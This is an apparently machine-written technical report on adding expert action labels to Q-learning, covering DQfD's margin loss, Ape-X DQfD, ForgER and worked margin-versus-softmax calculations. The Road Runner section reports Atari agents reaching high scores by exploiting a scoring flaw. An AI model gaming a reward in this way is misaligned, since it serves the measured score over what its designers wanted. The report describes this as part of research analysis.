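# Expert action labels in Q-learning: how margin and softmax corrections change value estimates

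## Q-learning and what an expert's action label adds

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how much reward each possible action will bring. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Learning this way can be slow. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that such algorithms typically need millions of steps of very poor performance before they reach good control, which is tolerable in a simulator but a serious problem on a real vehicle. Many real systems already have a competent operator and a log of that operator's actions. Learning from the log should improve sample efficiency, meaning how few environment steps or demonstrations a method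 needs to reach a given performance.

Q-learning works with numerical values, but the expert label in the log records only which action the expert took in each situation. There is no single obvious way to turn that choice into a value, and the methods researchers have tried shift the learned values in different directions.

### The update

Q-learning is usually formulated in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value (or action value) Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking a in s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

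For an agent that acts as well as possible from the next state onwards, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible rewards and next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing to do afterwards. Someone who knew every probability and reward could solve this equation directly. Reinforcement learning does without that knowledge, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, and estimates values from sampled transitions, each a record of state, action, reward and next state. Q-learning turns each transition into a small correction:

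Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the temporal-difference (TD) target. A TD update moves the old value towards this target, and α sets how far.

A program plans a courier's route and earns points for quick delivery. At the depot, its current value for "drive to the junction" is 4. The drive earns 1 point. Three roads leave the junction, and the program's current values are 6 for the bridge, 5 for the ring road and 2 for a back lane. With γ = 0.9, the TD target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With α = 0.5, the value of driving to the junction rises halfway to the target, from 4 to 5.2.

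The update does not depend on who chose to drive to the junction. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from transitions that another policy produced, including a human driver's.

### How a wrong value travels

Suppose the 6 is wrong because the program tried the bridge only once, on a day without traffic. The bridge is really worth 4.5, so the ring road, at 5, is the best way on. The correct target was 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but the program moved its estimate towards a target that was 0.9 too high. If the 6 is never corrected, repeated updates will make that estimate too high by the full 0.9. If the drive to the junction is also the depot's highest-valued action, the value at the stop before the depot will become 0.81 too high. The error spreads back along the route in this way, shrinking by a factor of γ at each step.

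Lucky errors of this kind are common because the maximum gives them more weight than unlucky ones. The expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. This upward bias is called overestimation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example in which one move ends the game with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The second move is slightly worse on average, but after a few tries some action will have given a high reward by chance. The maximum selects that action's estimate, so the agent may come to prefer the worse move.

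Overestimation does not require random rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered a state with at least two actions, m in total, that all have the same true value V, and estimates whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the highest estimate exceeds V by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions and errors of +1 and −1, the highest estimate is exactly 1 too high. If the errors are instead independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 1/3 for two actions and about 0.89 for the 18 actions of an Atari game controller.

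They also noted that a uniform error would be harmless, since making every value 10 points too high would leave the greedy policy unchanged. Errors that differ between states and actions do damage because bootstrapping (building targets out of one's own estimates) spreads false information about which states are worth reaching. Some recent theory suggests that overestimates also linger. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate guarantees for errors above and below the true values, and the guaranteed decay can be slower for errors above. This is a difference between two upper bounds, so it need not appear in every run, though Lee constructed examples in which it does.

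The classical remedy is double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of value estimates. It selects the best next action with one set and takes that action's value from the other, so an overestimate in the first set does not also inflate the target.

### Networks, and actions that nobody took

A video game has too many possible screen images for a table with one cell for each state and action. The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 system for Atari games, instead used a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. A replay buffer and a target network made training more stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions, and training draws random batches from it, so the network can reuse each transition and is less likely to train on a run of near-identical ones. The target network is a copy of the main network that is held fixed for a period of training and used to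 compute the TD targets. Without it, every update would also change the targets, and Murphy describes how this feedback can push the estimates towards infinity.

Overestimation persisted after both additions. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN's value estimates were well above what its policies earned, and on two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their Double DQN selects the next action with the main network and values it with the target network, and it learned much more stably. This only partly fixed the problem, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and tends to share its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two Q-functions on different batches, each supplying values for the other's targets. Their method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation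 further.

A different weakness matters more for expert data. The network outputs a value for every action, including those that nobody has tried in that state. A TD update fits only the output for the action taken, but it also changes the other outputs through the shared weights. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting error extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one experiment, they used a trained agent as the expert and recorded a million transitions as it controlled a simulated hopping robot. A second agent then learned only from these transitions, using a relative of DQN for continuous actions. The network gave optimistic values to actions unlike the expert's, and the agent soon switched to them. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn even though its data came from an expert.

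An agent that can act for itself can correct its overestimates. If it overvalues the bridge, it will drive over the bridge, meet the traffic and lower the estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed log never gets that correction. The problem persists in much newer methods, including policies that follow the gradient of a learned value network. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) reports that the variant which reached the highest Q-values chose the actions furthest from the dataset, and that those actions did not perform well.

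### What the label fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose an experienced courier takes the ring road at the junction. If she chooses well by the same reward, her action label shows that the ring road's true Q-value there is at least as high as the bridge's or the lane's.

The label does not show whether the bridge is better than the lane, or whether taking the bridge would add ten seconds or an hour to her trip. It would still be true if we added 100 to all three values or divided them by ten. It also doesn't include the reason for her choice or any information about streets where she never drives.

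An expert's label identifies the better action but not how much each action is worth, which matters because TD targets are calculated from action values. The program still values the bridge at 6 and the ring road at 5, and it has to reverse that order. It could lower the bridge to 4.5 or raise the ring road to 6.5, and either change would make the greedy policy at the junction correct. If it lowers the bridge, the target at the depot becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is correct. If it raises the ring road, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85, which is less accurate than the 6.4 it had before the expert's label.

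Most demonstration logs hold more than labels. When they include rewards and next states, the points the courier earned after choosing the ring road are direct evidence of that choice's value. Strictly, they estimate its value if she keeps driving in her own way, which cannot be higher than its value under the best possible driving. But they are evidence about the ring road only. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026), networks learned the values of a teacher's actions in planning problems and fitted them well, with average errors between 0.54 and 2.15. However, they gave the other actions nearly the same values, with average differences of only 0.71 to 0.96, and the resulting policies chose more or less at random. An expert's label adds the comparison that recorded rewards lack by marking the chosen action as better than the others, though it doesn't show by how much.

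### Copying the actions and skipping the values

Behaviour cloning uses the expert's labels without needing a reward or estimating Q-values. It treats the log as a supervised-learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the answer, and training makes the recorded actions more probable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. A clone of the courier would keep taking the ring road even after the bridge became quicker, because nothing in its training could reveal the change.

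Cloning also has trouble in states the expert rarely visits. Each action affects which state comes next, so one small mistake can take the clone to a state for which it has no examples, where it is likely to make another. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts this problem, covariate shift, among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes DAgger, a method that runs the learner's own policy and asks the expert to label the states it reaches, so the expert must be available during training.

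Cloning remains a serious alternative to Q-learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the compared reinforcement-learning methods failed. It advises checking for problems such as poor data coverage before blaming a failed imitation on supervised learning itself. Q-learning has a narrower advantage, which is that it keeps a running estimate of each action's value and so has some means of detecting that the expert was wrong.

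### Three ways in

Expert data can enter Q-learning through the replay buffer, the loss or update, or the starting values. A single method may use more than one of these.

Q-learning treats demonstrations in the replay buffer like any other transitions. The TD update uses their rewards but not the fact that an expert chose the actions. Hester and colleagues review two early attempts from 2016 to use demonstrations this way. Human Experience Replay mixed human and agent transitions in each batch but performed only slightly better than a random agent. Replay Buffer Spiking filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start but did not keep them there permanently.

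Using the label itself requires a change to the Q-learning loss or update. This report calls any addition that raises the labelled action's value relative to the others an expert-action term. One example is the margin loss, which adds a penalty unless the expert's action has a value above every other action's by a fixed amount. Another is the softmax correction, which adds to each Q-value a weight times the difference between the action's label (1 for the expert's action, 0 for the others) and its softmax probability. The label contains no magnitudes, so the designer has to choose the margin or the weight.

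The third option is to set the Q-values before learning begins and leave the rest to TD updates. *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the speed of Q-learning depends heavily on the quality of its initial values, so good ones can greatly reduce the experience needed. Updates correct bad values only where the agent explores, so in a table, an action that never occurs in the data keeps its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the solution of an altered problem, in which every missing action ends the episode and gives its initial value as the reward.

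### Copying and overriding

An imperfect expert sometimes takes an action that isn't best for the stated reward. For example, the courier might take the ring road even though the bridge is now quicker.

An expert may take a longer route from habit, because a bridge was closed for years and she never checked whether it had reopened. A program that learns to follow her loses minutes on every trip. Copying, in this sense, means following the expert's action where another action would have served the task better.

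Or she may avoid the bridge because it leads past a primary school just as the children come out. The points measure only delivery time, so a program that follows its learned values sends the van past the school. This is overriding, which means departing from the expert's action when that action served an aim the reward does not measure.

The two logs are identical. Both contain the label "ring road", and in both worlds the bridge earns more points when the program tries it. A strong, permanent expert-action term keeps the van away from the school but also preserves the pointless habit, while a weak or fading one drops the habit but sends the van past the school. No strength gets both cases right, because they differ in her reason for choosing the ring road, which is in neither the labels nor the rewards.

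## A margin loss on 42 Atari games: Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2017, applies a margin loss to the demonstrations at full strength throughout training. Researchers who had added a margin to value learning a few years earlier used it more cautiously, and two later methods that built on DQfD reduced it.

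### Where the margin came from

*Learning from Limited Demonstrations* (Kim, Farahmand and colleagues, 2013) added expert labels to approximate policy iteration, a relative of Q-learning that alternates between estimating the Q-values of the current policy and switching to the policy that is greedy for those estimates. Wherever the expert had acted, a constraint on the estimates required the value of the expert's action to be at least 1 above the value of every other action. Because the expert could make mistakes, the program was allowed to violate these constraints, with a penalty that depended on an adjustable weight. With a weight of zero, the program ignored the expert's labels, and with a very large weight it did little except classify states by the expert's action.

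The researchers chose the weight on each expert label based on how good the expert was. In one test, a simulated car had to reach a target speed and hold it. Each label had a weight of 1 if the expert was optimal and 0.01 if it was not. When the expert acted at random half the time, the method still learned to drive well. But policy iteration without any expert-action term also learned to drive well, and the researchers knew in advance to give this expert little weight.

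Kim and colleagues also gave a wheeled robot a single demonstration of a route around boxes and a couch. The weight started at 0.9 and fell as the robot collected its own data. After 11 rounds, or about 18 minutes of training, the robot reached the goal in 36.1 seconds, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. Neither cloning the demonstration nor policy iteration alone reached the goal. Reducing the weight also has some theoretical support. Kim and colleagues proved a bound on the Bellman error, the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The bound guarantees a small error when the agent's own data far outnumber the expert's and the weight shrinks towards zero.

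In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, attached the margin to a different equation. They pointed out that the early policies in policy iteration can be completely different from the expert's. The true Q-values of a bad policy need not rank the expert's action first, so a constraint that makes them do so introduces an error. The Bellman optimality equation describes the values under the best policy, and there a near-optimal expert's actions should come out on top. Piot and colleagues therefore minimised the error in that equation together with a penalty, which for one demonstrated state is

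J_E(Q) = max [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

The maximum runs over all actions a, and a_E is the expert's action. The margin l is 0 for the expert's action and a positive amount for any other. If that amount is 1, the loss is equivalent to the penalty Kim and colleagues had used.

DQfD uses this formula with a margin of 0.8. At the courier's junction, the program values the bridge at 6, the ring road at 5 and the lane at 2, and the label is "ring road". The terms inside the maximum are 6.8, 5 and 2.8, so the penalty is 6.8 − 5 = 1.8. It reaches zero once the ring road's value is 0.8 above the bridge's. The lane adds nothing because its value is already more than 0.8 below the ring road's. The penalty pushes the gap to 0.8 even where the true gap is smaller, which biases the values.

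### Four losses

DQfD trains its network on a weighted sum of four losses:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the 1-step TD loss, the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its TD target. DQfD computes the target the same way Double DQN does.

J_n does the same with a target that looks ten steps ahead:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ⁹ r_{t+9} + γ¹⁰ max Q(s_{t+10}, a)

With 1-step updates, the effect of a reward moves back one state at a time. The 10-step target carries it back ten states at once, which helps when demonstrations are few and rewards are rare. The ten rewards are those the human player earned, so any mistakes in those ten steps also lower the target.

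J_E is the margin loss. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are 1, so the margin loss and the 10-step loss have the same weight as the 1-step loss. J_L2 penalises large network weights, with λ₃ = 0.00001, to keep the network from overfitting a small set of demonstrations.

The margin loss matters most during pretraining, when the network learns from the demonstrations alone. In each recorded state the player took one of 18 possible actions, and the recorded rewards give no evidence about the other 17. If the network assigns the highest value to one of those 17, that arbitrary value enters the TD target and spreads to the estimates for earlier states. This is the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues described a year later, and the agent cannot correct it until it starts playing.

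The margin loss pushes the values of the 17 untested actions below the value of the player's action. The maximum at the next state is then usually the value of the player's action, and the recorded rewards provide evidence about that value. Hester and colleagues describe this as grounding the unseen actions in reasonable values. The untested values are still guesses, but they are now usually too low to affect the estimates for earlier states.

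Pretraining on the margin loss alone would fail for a different reason. Suppose a network assigns 0.8 to the player's action and 0 to every other action, in every state. The margin loss is then zero everywhere and the greedy policy copies the player perfectly. But if an action earns 1 point and γ is 0.9, the TD target for that action is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72, more than twice its value. The values rank actions within a state but are not consistent from one state to the next, so they violate the Bellman equation. Once TD learning began, it would change values everywhere and might undo the copied policy. Hester and colleagues argue that the network needs all four losses during pretraining to learn a representation that the later change in training signal will not destroy.

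### From pretraining to play

The agent starts playing after 750,000 pretraining updates. It takes the greedy action about 99% of the time and a random one otherwise, and it stores each transition in the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. Every loss applies to the demonstrations throughout training, but the margin loss does not apply to the agent's own transitions because they have no expert label.

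In DQfD, prioritised replay determines the ratio of demonstrations to agent data in training. It draws a transition more often if its last TD error was large. DQfD adds a constant to that error, 1 for a demonstration and 0.001 for the agent's own transition, and raises the sum to the power 0.4 to get the transition's relative chance of being drawn. If the network already predicts two transitions perfectly, a demonstration is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as an agent transition. If both have an error of 1, the demonstration is only about 1.3 times as likely. The bonus mainly ensures that the network keeps training on demonstrations it already predicts well. On most games, the demonstrations' share settled at a nearly constant level. On the hardest ones, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it grew as the agent reached new screens.

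### Results on 42 games

Hester and colleagues chose 42 Atari games at random and had a person play each one between three and twelve times. This gave them between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game, whereas the Go program AlphaGo had learned from 30 million human moves. They ran three learners four times on each game: DQfD, a behaviour clone trained on the same demonstrations, and PDD DQN (prioritised duelling double DQN), a strong deep Q-network of the time that learned only from its own play. They gave PDD DQN the 10-step loss too, so that the benefit of that loss would not be credited to the demonstrations.

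Earlier Atari agents had usually cut every reward to at most 1, so a 25,000-point reward in the game Private Eye counted no more than a 10-point one. Hester and colleagues instead replaced each reward r with log(1 + |r|), keeping its sign, which turned 10 points into 2.4 and 25,000 points into 10.1. This preserves the order of single rewards but not of sums, since five rewards of 10 now add up to more than one of 25,000. A single point becomes 0.69, so a margin of 0.8 is slightly larger than the reward for scoring one point immediately.

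With demonstrations, DQfD outscored PDD DQN over the first million steps on 41 of the 42 games, and PDD DQN took about 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD's initial score was also higher than the clone's on 31 games, although both had learned from the same demonstrations. Hester and colleagues attribute this advantage over the clone to the TD loss helping the network generalise from the demonstrations.

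The eventual scores were much closer. In each agent's best stretch of 3 million steps, DQfD was ahead on 20 games and PDD DQN on 22. DQfD also beat every previously published result in the comparison on 11 games. But PDD DQN scored even higher on four of those (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar) without demonstrations, so at least part of those records must come from features that the two agents shared.

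Hester and colleagues report that DQfD beat the best demonstration on 14 games. They include Amidar, although DQfD's listed score of 2,325 is just below the best demonstration's 2,341. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) later put the count at 13. By either count, DQfD does more than imitate, since the clone fell short of the best demonstration on every game. The result is weaker evidence that demonstrations help an agent surpass the demonstrator, because PDD DQN beat the best demonstration on 11 of the same 14 games without having seen any demonstrations.

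Individual games differ widely:

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | PDD DQN | DQfD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,655 | 101,340 | 19,123 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |

Hero is the strongest evidence for the method, since DQfD scored higher there than both the human demonstrator and PDD DQN, which learned without demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, PDD DQN almost never scored. DQfD did, but it reached less than a seventh of the best demonstration's score. In Private Eye, DQfD did no better than the behavioral clone, so most of its advantage over PDD DQN there could have come from imitation alone.

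On Video Pinball, DQfD seems to have copied the demonstrations. PDD DQN scored three times as much as the best demonstration, while DQfD scored below it. These scores don't show that the margin loss was responsible, because DQfD also differed from PDD DQN in its pretraining, its L2 loss and the demonstrations in its buffer.

Some of the labels were probably impossible to learn. On most games, the clone could not reproduce all of the player's actions, even on the demonstrations it was trained on. The agent's input is a stack of four small grey images, and a person may act on information missing from those images. When that happens, the margin loss penalizes the network for failing to make distinctions that it cannot make from its input.

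### What the margin loss contributed

Hester and colleagues tested which parts of DQfD mattered by removing them one at a time on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about ungrounded values. Removing the 10-step loss lowered early scores nearly as much.

On the same two games, Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with three other ways of using the same demonstrations. Two were the replay methods from 2016, Replay Buffer Spiking and Human Experience Replay, which have no expert-action term. The researchers added prioritised replay and 10-step returns to both, but both still did far worse than DQfD.

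The other competitor was Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories (ADET), a 2016 method that does have an expert-action term. It uses the cross-entropy loss common in classification, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the expert's action. Reducing that loss pushes the Q-values in the direction of the softmax correction. The original ADET used demonstrations from a trained DQN agent and no pretraining, but the version in this comparison was essentially DQfD with cross-entropy in place of the margin loss. On both games, it did much better than the two replay-only methods and worse than DQfD.

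So having an expert-action term made a bigger difference than the choice between margin and cross-entropy. The evidence that the margin is better is thin, because it comes from two of the 42 games, both among the 11 on which DQfD had set records.

### Road Runner

In Road Runner, agents usually reach superhuman scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, with behavior very different from human play. The human demonstrator's best score was 20,200, and the game had the smallest demonstration set, with 5,574 transitions. DQfD was ahead of PDD DQN for the first 36 million steps and level with it afterwards. DQfD's final score was about two and a half times the demonstrator's best, which suggests that it had found the exploit too.

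A margin loss that never faded did not prevent this. One likely reason is that the loss applies only to recorded states. An agent that plays differently soon reaches states the player never saw, where there are no labels and the TD updates follow the agent's own high rewards. Similarly, the courier's labels can keep the van away from the school at junctions where she has driven, but there are no labels for a van that approaches by another street.

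DQfD's departure from the demonstrations was correct if only the score matters, and keeping to them would have been mere copying. But if the designers wanted the game played as people play it, and used points as a rough measure of that, the departure discarded the human behavior they wanted.

### Ape-X DQfD: the margin on a single episode

Pohlen and colleagues combined DQfD with Ape-X, a system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their transitions to one learner. In Ape-X DQfD, they applied the margin loss only to the highest-scoring human episode for each game, but still used the other episodes for TD learning. They did no pretraining, and every batch contained 25% demonstrations and 75% agent data.

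They made two further changes for reasons unrelated to the labels. They compressed the Q-values instead of the rewards, and proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic environment. They also raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent could plan about ten times as far ahead. Updating one state's value then tended to change the next state's value too, and learning became unstable. They added a loss that penalised changes to the next state's value, and without it performance eventually collapsed.

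On the same 42 games and with the same demonstrations, Ape-X DQfD scored higher than DQfD on 39. It beat an average human on 39 and the best demonstration on 32. A slightly larger network raised these counts to 40 and 34. Ape-X DQfD was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. With the standard network, it averaged 29,384 points in that game, compared with DQfD's 4,638. In Road Runner it reached 507,213, about 25 times the best demonstration.

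The demonstrations did not help in every game. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is an average human, Ape-X DQfD with the standard network had a median score of 339%. Ape-X DQN, the same kind of system without demonstrations, had a median of 421%, though it used 360 parallel players rather than 128. The agent with demonstrations scored much higher in Private Eye (100,747 against 50) and Kangaroo (47,677 against 1,416), but much lower in Seaquest (13,604 against 392,952), which an agent can explore well by itself. Other differences between the systems may explain some of the Seaquest gap. Still, after removing the demonstrations from their own system on six games, Pohlen and colleagues concluded that the bias from expert data helps in some games and harms in others.

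Pohlen and colleagues also removed only the margin loss on those six games. This made no significant difference, although removing the same term had made DQfD much worse. They think this is most likely because their margin loss covered only one episode, so there was little to remove. The lack of pretraining may also have contributed. DQfD needed the margin to hold down untested values during pretraining, when it could not act. Ape-X DQfD had 128 players testing its overestimates from the beginning, so real rewards could correct bad values before they spread far. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the margin loss was not what made the demonstrations useful in this system, since performance on the games with rare rewards fell severely without the demonstrations.

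### ForgER: demonstrations that fade out

Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, returned to the idea of weakening the expert's influence over time. Their method, ForgER, uses DQfD's four losses with a margin of 0.4 and pretrains on demonstrations alone. During play, the demonstrations' share of each batch falls linearly from 100% to zero by a chosen episode. The margin loss applies only to demonstrations, so it disappears along with them.

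They tested this on Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, using good, mediocre and bad demonstrations from one trained agent. The good ones scored between 100 and 200 points, the mediocre ones between 0 and 100, and the bad ones, in which the lander broke, between −100 and 0. Each result is an average of ten runs.

With good demonstrations, the agent made its big improvement only after the demonstrations were gone. Its score dipped briefly when their share became small, then rose well above the expert's. Dropping them immediately after pretraining gained nothing, because the agent still needed them early on. With bad demonstrations, the agent did better the faster it forgot them. The right speed therefore depends on how good the expert is, and Skrynnik and colleagues treat it as a setting that ForgER's users tune for each task. Kim and colleagues similarly had to choose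 a weight to suit the expert.

Surprisingly, DQfD learned more from the mediocre landings than from the good ones. Skrynnik and colleagues explain that the mediocre landings covered a wider range of states, which made it harder for the margin loss to overfit. A misleading expert is a more serious problem for DQfD because its margin loss never fades.

Forgetting did not solve every problem with poor demonstrations. Skrynnik and colleagues compared ForgER with Policy Optimization with Demonstrations, which uses expert data to guide exploration and has no margin loss, on three simple control tasks. The two methods performed comparably with high-scoring demonstrations, but ForgER did worse with low-scoring ones.

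The largest test used Minecraft, where a player must collect materials and make tools in a long sequence before mining a diamond. ForgER made an iron pickaxe, the last tool before the diamond, in 43 of 1,000 episodes. The best entry in an earlier competition, from the same group, made one in 12. With a hand-adjusted order of subtasks, ForgER made the pickaxe in 83 episodes and found one diamond. These gains may not be due to forgetting alone, because ForgER also extracted subtasks from the demonstrations and reused data between them.

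In a narrower comparison, ForgER scored 62 and DQfD 49 on Treechop, a Minecraft task in which the agent earns a point for each unit of wood, up to 64. ForgER's final TD loss was a little more than half of DQfD's, so its values agreed better with the Bellman equation. Maps of the image regions that influenced each network's choices showed DQfD responding to blocks unrelated to trees. Skrynnik and colleagues blame the margin loss for this overfitting. That is plausible, but ForgER removes the demonstrations from TD learning at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement.

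They also tried different ways of translating human actions into the agent's smaller set. A person can turn the camera by any angle, while the agent has only a few fixed turns, so a good human action can become a bad label. With a crude translation into 7 actions, forgetting the demonstrations worked better than keeping them at a fixed 10% of each batch. With a better translation into 10 actions, the difference was insignificant. The demonstrators had played equally well in both cases.

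## One decision worked by hand: margin and softmax terms compared

DQfD did better with its margin loss than with ADET's cross-entropy loss, but only on two games, and game scores do not measure what either loss does to the Q-values. This section calculates those effects by hand for one decision, the courier's junction, with values on a smaller scale than before. The figures are this reference's own calculations, not experimental results.

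### The softmax correction as a gradient

The softmax correction follows from an assumption about how experts choose. Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, assume that an expert usually takes the best action but sometimes a worse one, with probabilities proportional to exp(ηQ∗). The program does not have the optimal values Q∗, so it uses its own estimates:

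π(a) = exp(ηQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ηQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b in state s. The constant η describes how reliable the expert is. If three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, an expert with η = 1 takes the best one 40% of the time, and an expert with η = 10 takes it 73% of the time.

Given the label a_E, the program can ask which changes to its Q-values would make that label more probable. The logarithm of the label's probability is

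log π(a_E) = ηQ(s, a_E) − log Σ exp(ηQ(s, b))

Now change one value, Q(s, a), by a small amount. The first term changes at rate η if a is the expert's action and not at all otherwise. The second term changes at rate η exp(ηQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ηQ(s, b)), which is ηπ(a). The slope is therefore

η [ 1(a = a_E) − π(a) ]

where 1(a = a_E) is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. This is the softmax correction, and reducing ADET's cross-entropy loss applies the same push. Che and colleagues multiply the correction by a further weight that shrinks as the agent gains experience.

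If an expert passes through the same state many times, the average label for each action is the frequency with which she takes it. When those frequencies equal the softmax probabilities of the true values, the pushes cancel on average and the correction adds no bias. This condition is demanding, because with true values of 1.0 and 1.2 and η = 1, she would have to take the worse action 45% of the time. If she always takes the same road, out of skill or habit, the push never cancels.

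### Three pushes on the same values

Suppose the program values the ring road at 1.0, the bridge at 0.9 and the lane at 0.5, and the label is "ring road". With a margin of 0.8 and η = 1, one step of each method pushes the values in these proportions:

| Action | Q-value | Margin loss | Strict margin loss | Softmax correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring road (label) | 1.0 | +1 | +1 | +0.60 |
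| Bridge | 0.9 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| Lane | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.24 |

The margin loss acts only on the labeled action and its highest-valued alternative, so it raises the ring road's value estimate and lowers the bridge's at full strength. It does not change the lane's estimate, although that is also within 0.8 of the ring road's.

The strict version lowers the values of both the bridge and the lane. *Policy learning in SE(3) action spaces* (Wang, Kohler and Platt, 2020) calls this method Strict DQfD (SDQfD). Its loss averages Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) − Q(s, a_E) over every action for which that quantity is positive. Here it is 0.7 for the bridge and 0.3 for the lane, so the loss is 0.5. Each action gets half of the downward push, regardless of how far it is inside the margin.

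The softmax correction divides the downward push between the bridge and the lane according to their probabilities, so the bridge gets more. The correction is weaker here than the margin loss, but it continues past a gap of 0.8 because the ring road's softmax probability never reaches 1.

An expert-action term widens the gap between the labelled action and the other actions. The pushes in every column add up to zero, so the average of the action values doesn't change, at least when the values are stored in a table.

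Rescaling the rewards also changes how strongly the expert label affects the values under both terms. If every reward were ten times as large, the values would be 10, 9 and 5. The ring road would be more than 0.8 ahead, so the margin loss would be zero. The softmax push on the ring road would fall from 0.60 to 0.27.

Wang and colleagues designed the strict loss for robots that build structures from blocks, where an action is a position and an angle at which to grip or release. Hoang, Dinh and Nguyen (2023), in *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations*, count 1,048,576 possible actions in a task of this kind. The ordinary margin loss corrects one action at a time, while cross-entropy corrects all of them. Wang and colleagues accept that this can make ADET learn faster than DQfD when there are many actions, but they object that cross-entropy's penalty on the other actions has no finite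 limit, which can cause serious errors in the Q-values.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two difficult building tasks in simulation. SDQfD and ADET did much better than DQfD, and SDQfD was slightly ahead of ADET. Hester and colleagues found the reverse order for DQfD and ADET on two Atari games, which have at most 18 actions, so the number of actions may matter more than the choice between a margin and a softmax. SDQfD and DQfD push action values down equally hard in total, so SDQfD's advantage over DQfD is probably due to how the network generalises, since pushing down the values of many actions gives the network more information about where the good ones are. The comparison does not test mistaken experts, because Wang and colleagues made their demonstrations by taking finished structures apart and reversing the recordings.

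### Where the values come to rest

TD updates pull against the expert-action term, and the values settle where the two balance. Suppose the bridge has reopened and the expert hasn't noticed. The ring road is really worth 1.0 and the bridge 1.2. The replay buffer contains equal amounts of data on both roads, so TD learning alone would find the correct values. The label still says "ring road". The total loss is

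½(Q_R − 1.0)² + ½(Q_B − 1.2)² + 0.5 J

where Q_R and Q_B are the values of the ring road and the bridge, and J is the margin loss or the cross-entropy loss. A weight of 0.5 on J with halved squares gives the same balance as DQfD's equal weights with full squares.

We start with the softmax version, where p is the softmax probability of the bridge. The gradient of the loss is zero when Q_R = 1.0 + 0.5p and Q_B = 1.2 − 0.5p, so the gap Q_R − Q_B is p − 0.2. The softmax also requires p = 1/(1 + exp(gap)). Both equations hold when p is about 0.44 and the gap is about 0.24. The ring road's value is then about 1.22 and the bridge's is about 0.98.

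The margin loss pushes the two values apart at full strength until the ring road's value exceeds the bridge's by 0.8. With a weight of 0.5, it can raise the ring road's value by 0.5 to 1.50 and lower the bridge's by 0.5 to 0.70. The gap is then exactly 0.8, so the values stop changing.

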